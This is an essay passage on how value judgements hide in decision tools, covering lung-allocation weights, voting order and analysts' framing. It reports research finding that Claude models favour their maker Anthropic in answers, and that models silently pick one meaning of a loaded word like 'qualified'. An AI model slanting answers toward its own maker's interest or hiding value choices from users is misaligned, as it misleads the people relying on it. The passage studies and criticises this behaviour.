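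This problem predates AI, since the old lung rules gave ease of delivery an unstated weight of 81%. But the weight a language model gives each consideration may be harder to find. *Value Leakage* (2026) changes one detail of a question, such as which AI company it mentions, to test whether a model's values influence its answer against the user's wishes. The paper infers from such tests that Claude models favour Anthropic, which makes them. Officials could similarly check whether a model judged the same study more harshly when it supported a school ban. Passing this test wouldn't prove the model neutral in general, because it might have no preference about that policy.

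A model can also hide a value judgement in how it interprets a word. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a manager who asks which applicant is most "qualified". The model may choose one meaning, such as productivity, and present it as the only one. Similarly, a minister who asked for the "fairest" school policy might get a ranking based on equality of opportunity and not learn that the ranking left out parents' liberty.

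### Who draws up the menu?

Even if people make the final choice, whoever prepares it can influence the result. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that human control means little if people quickly approve what a machine suggests. The order of votes can matter too. In the earlier example of three voters, each school policy loses a majority vote to one of the others. If the voters choose between two policies and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. An official who sets the order can therefore pick the result, even if everyone votes honestly.

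Analysts may steer a choice without meaning to. A point on a graph can look critical because the curve bends sharply there, but how sharply it bends depends on the scale of the axes. Analysts who search only by trying different weighted sums will omit balanced policies like R from the options they present.

Governments can reduce this risk by letting critics commission their own analyses and add options before a vote. The lung committee had a tool that let members change the weights and see how patients moved up or down the list. But the tool covered only factors that someone had already chosen and measured. When HRSA staff told the committee that there was a lot of interest in patients' quality of life, another attendee replied that this outcome was hard to predict from the data OPTN collected.
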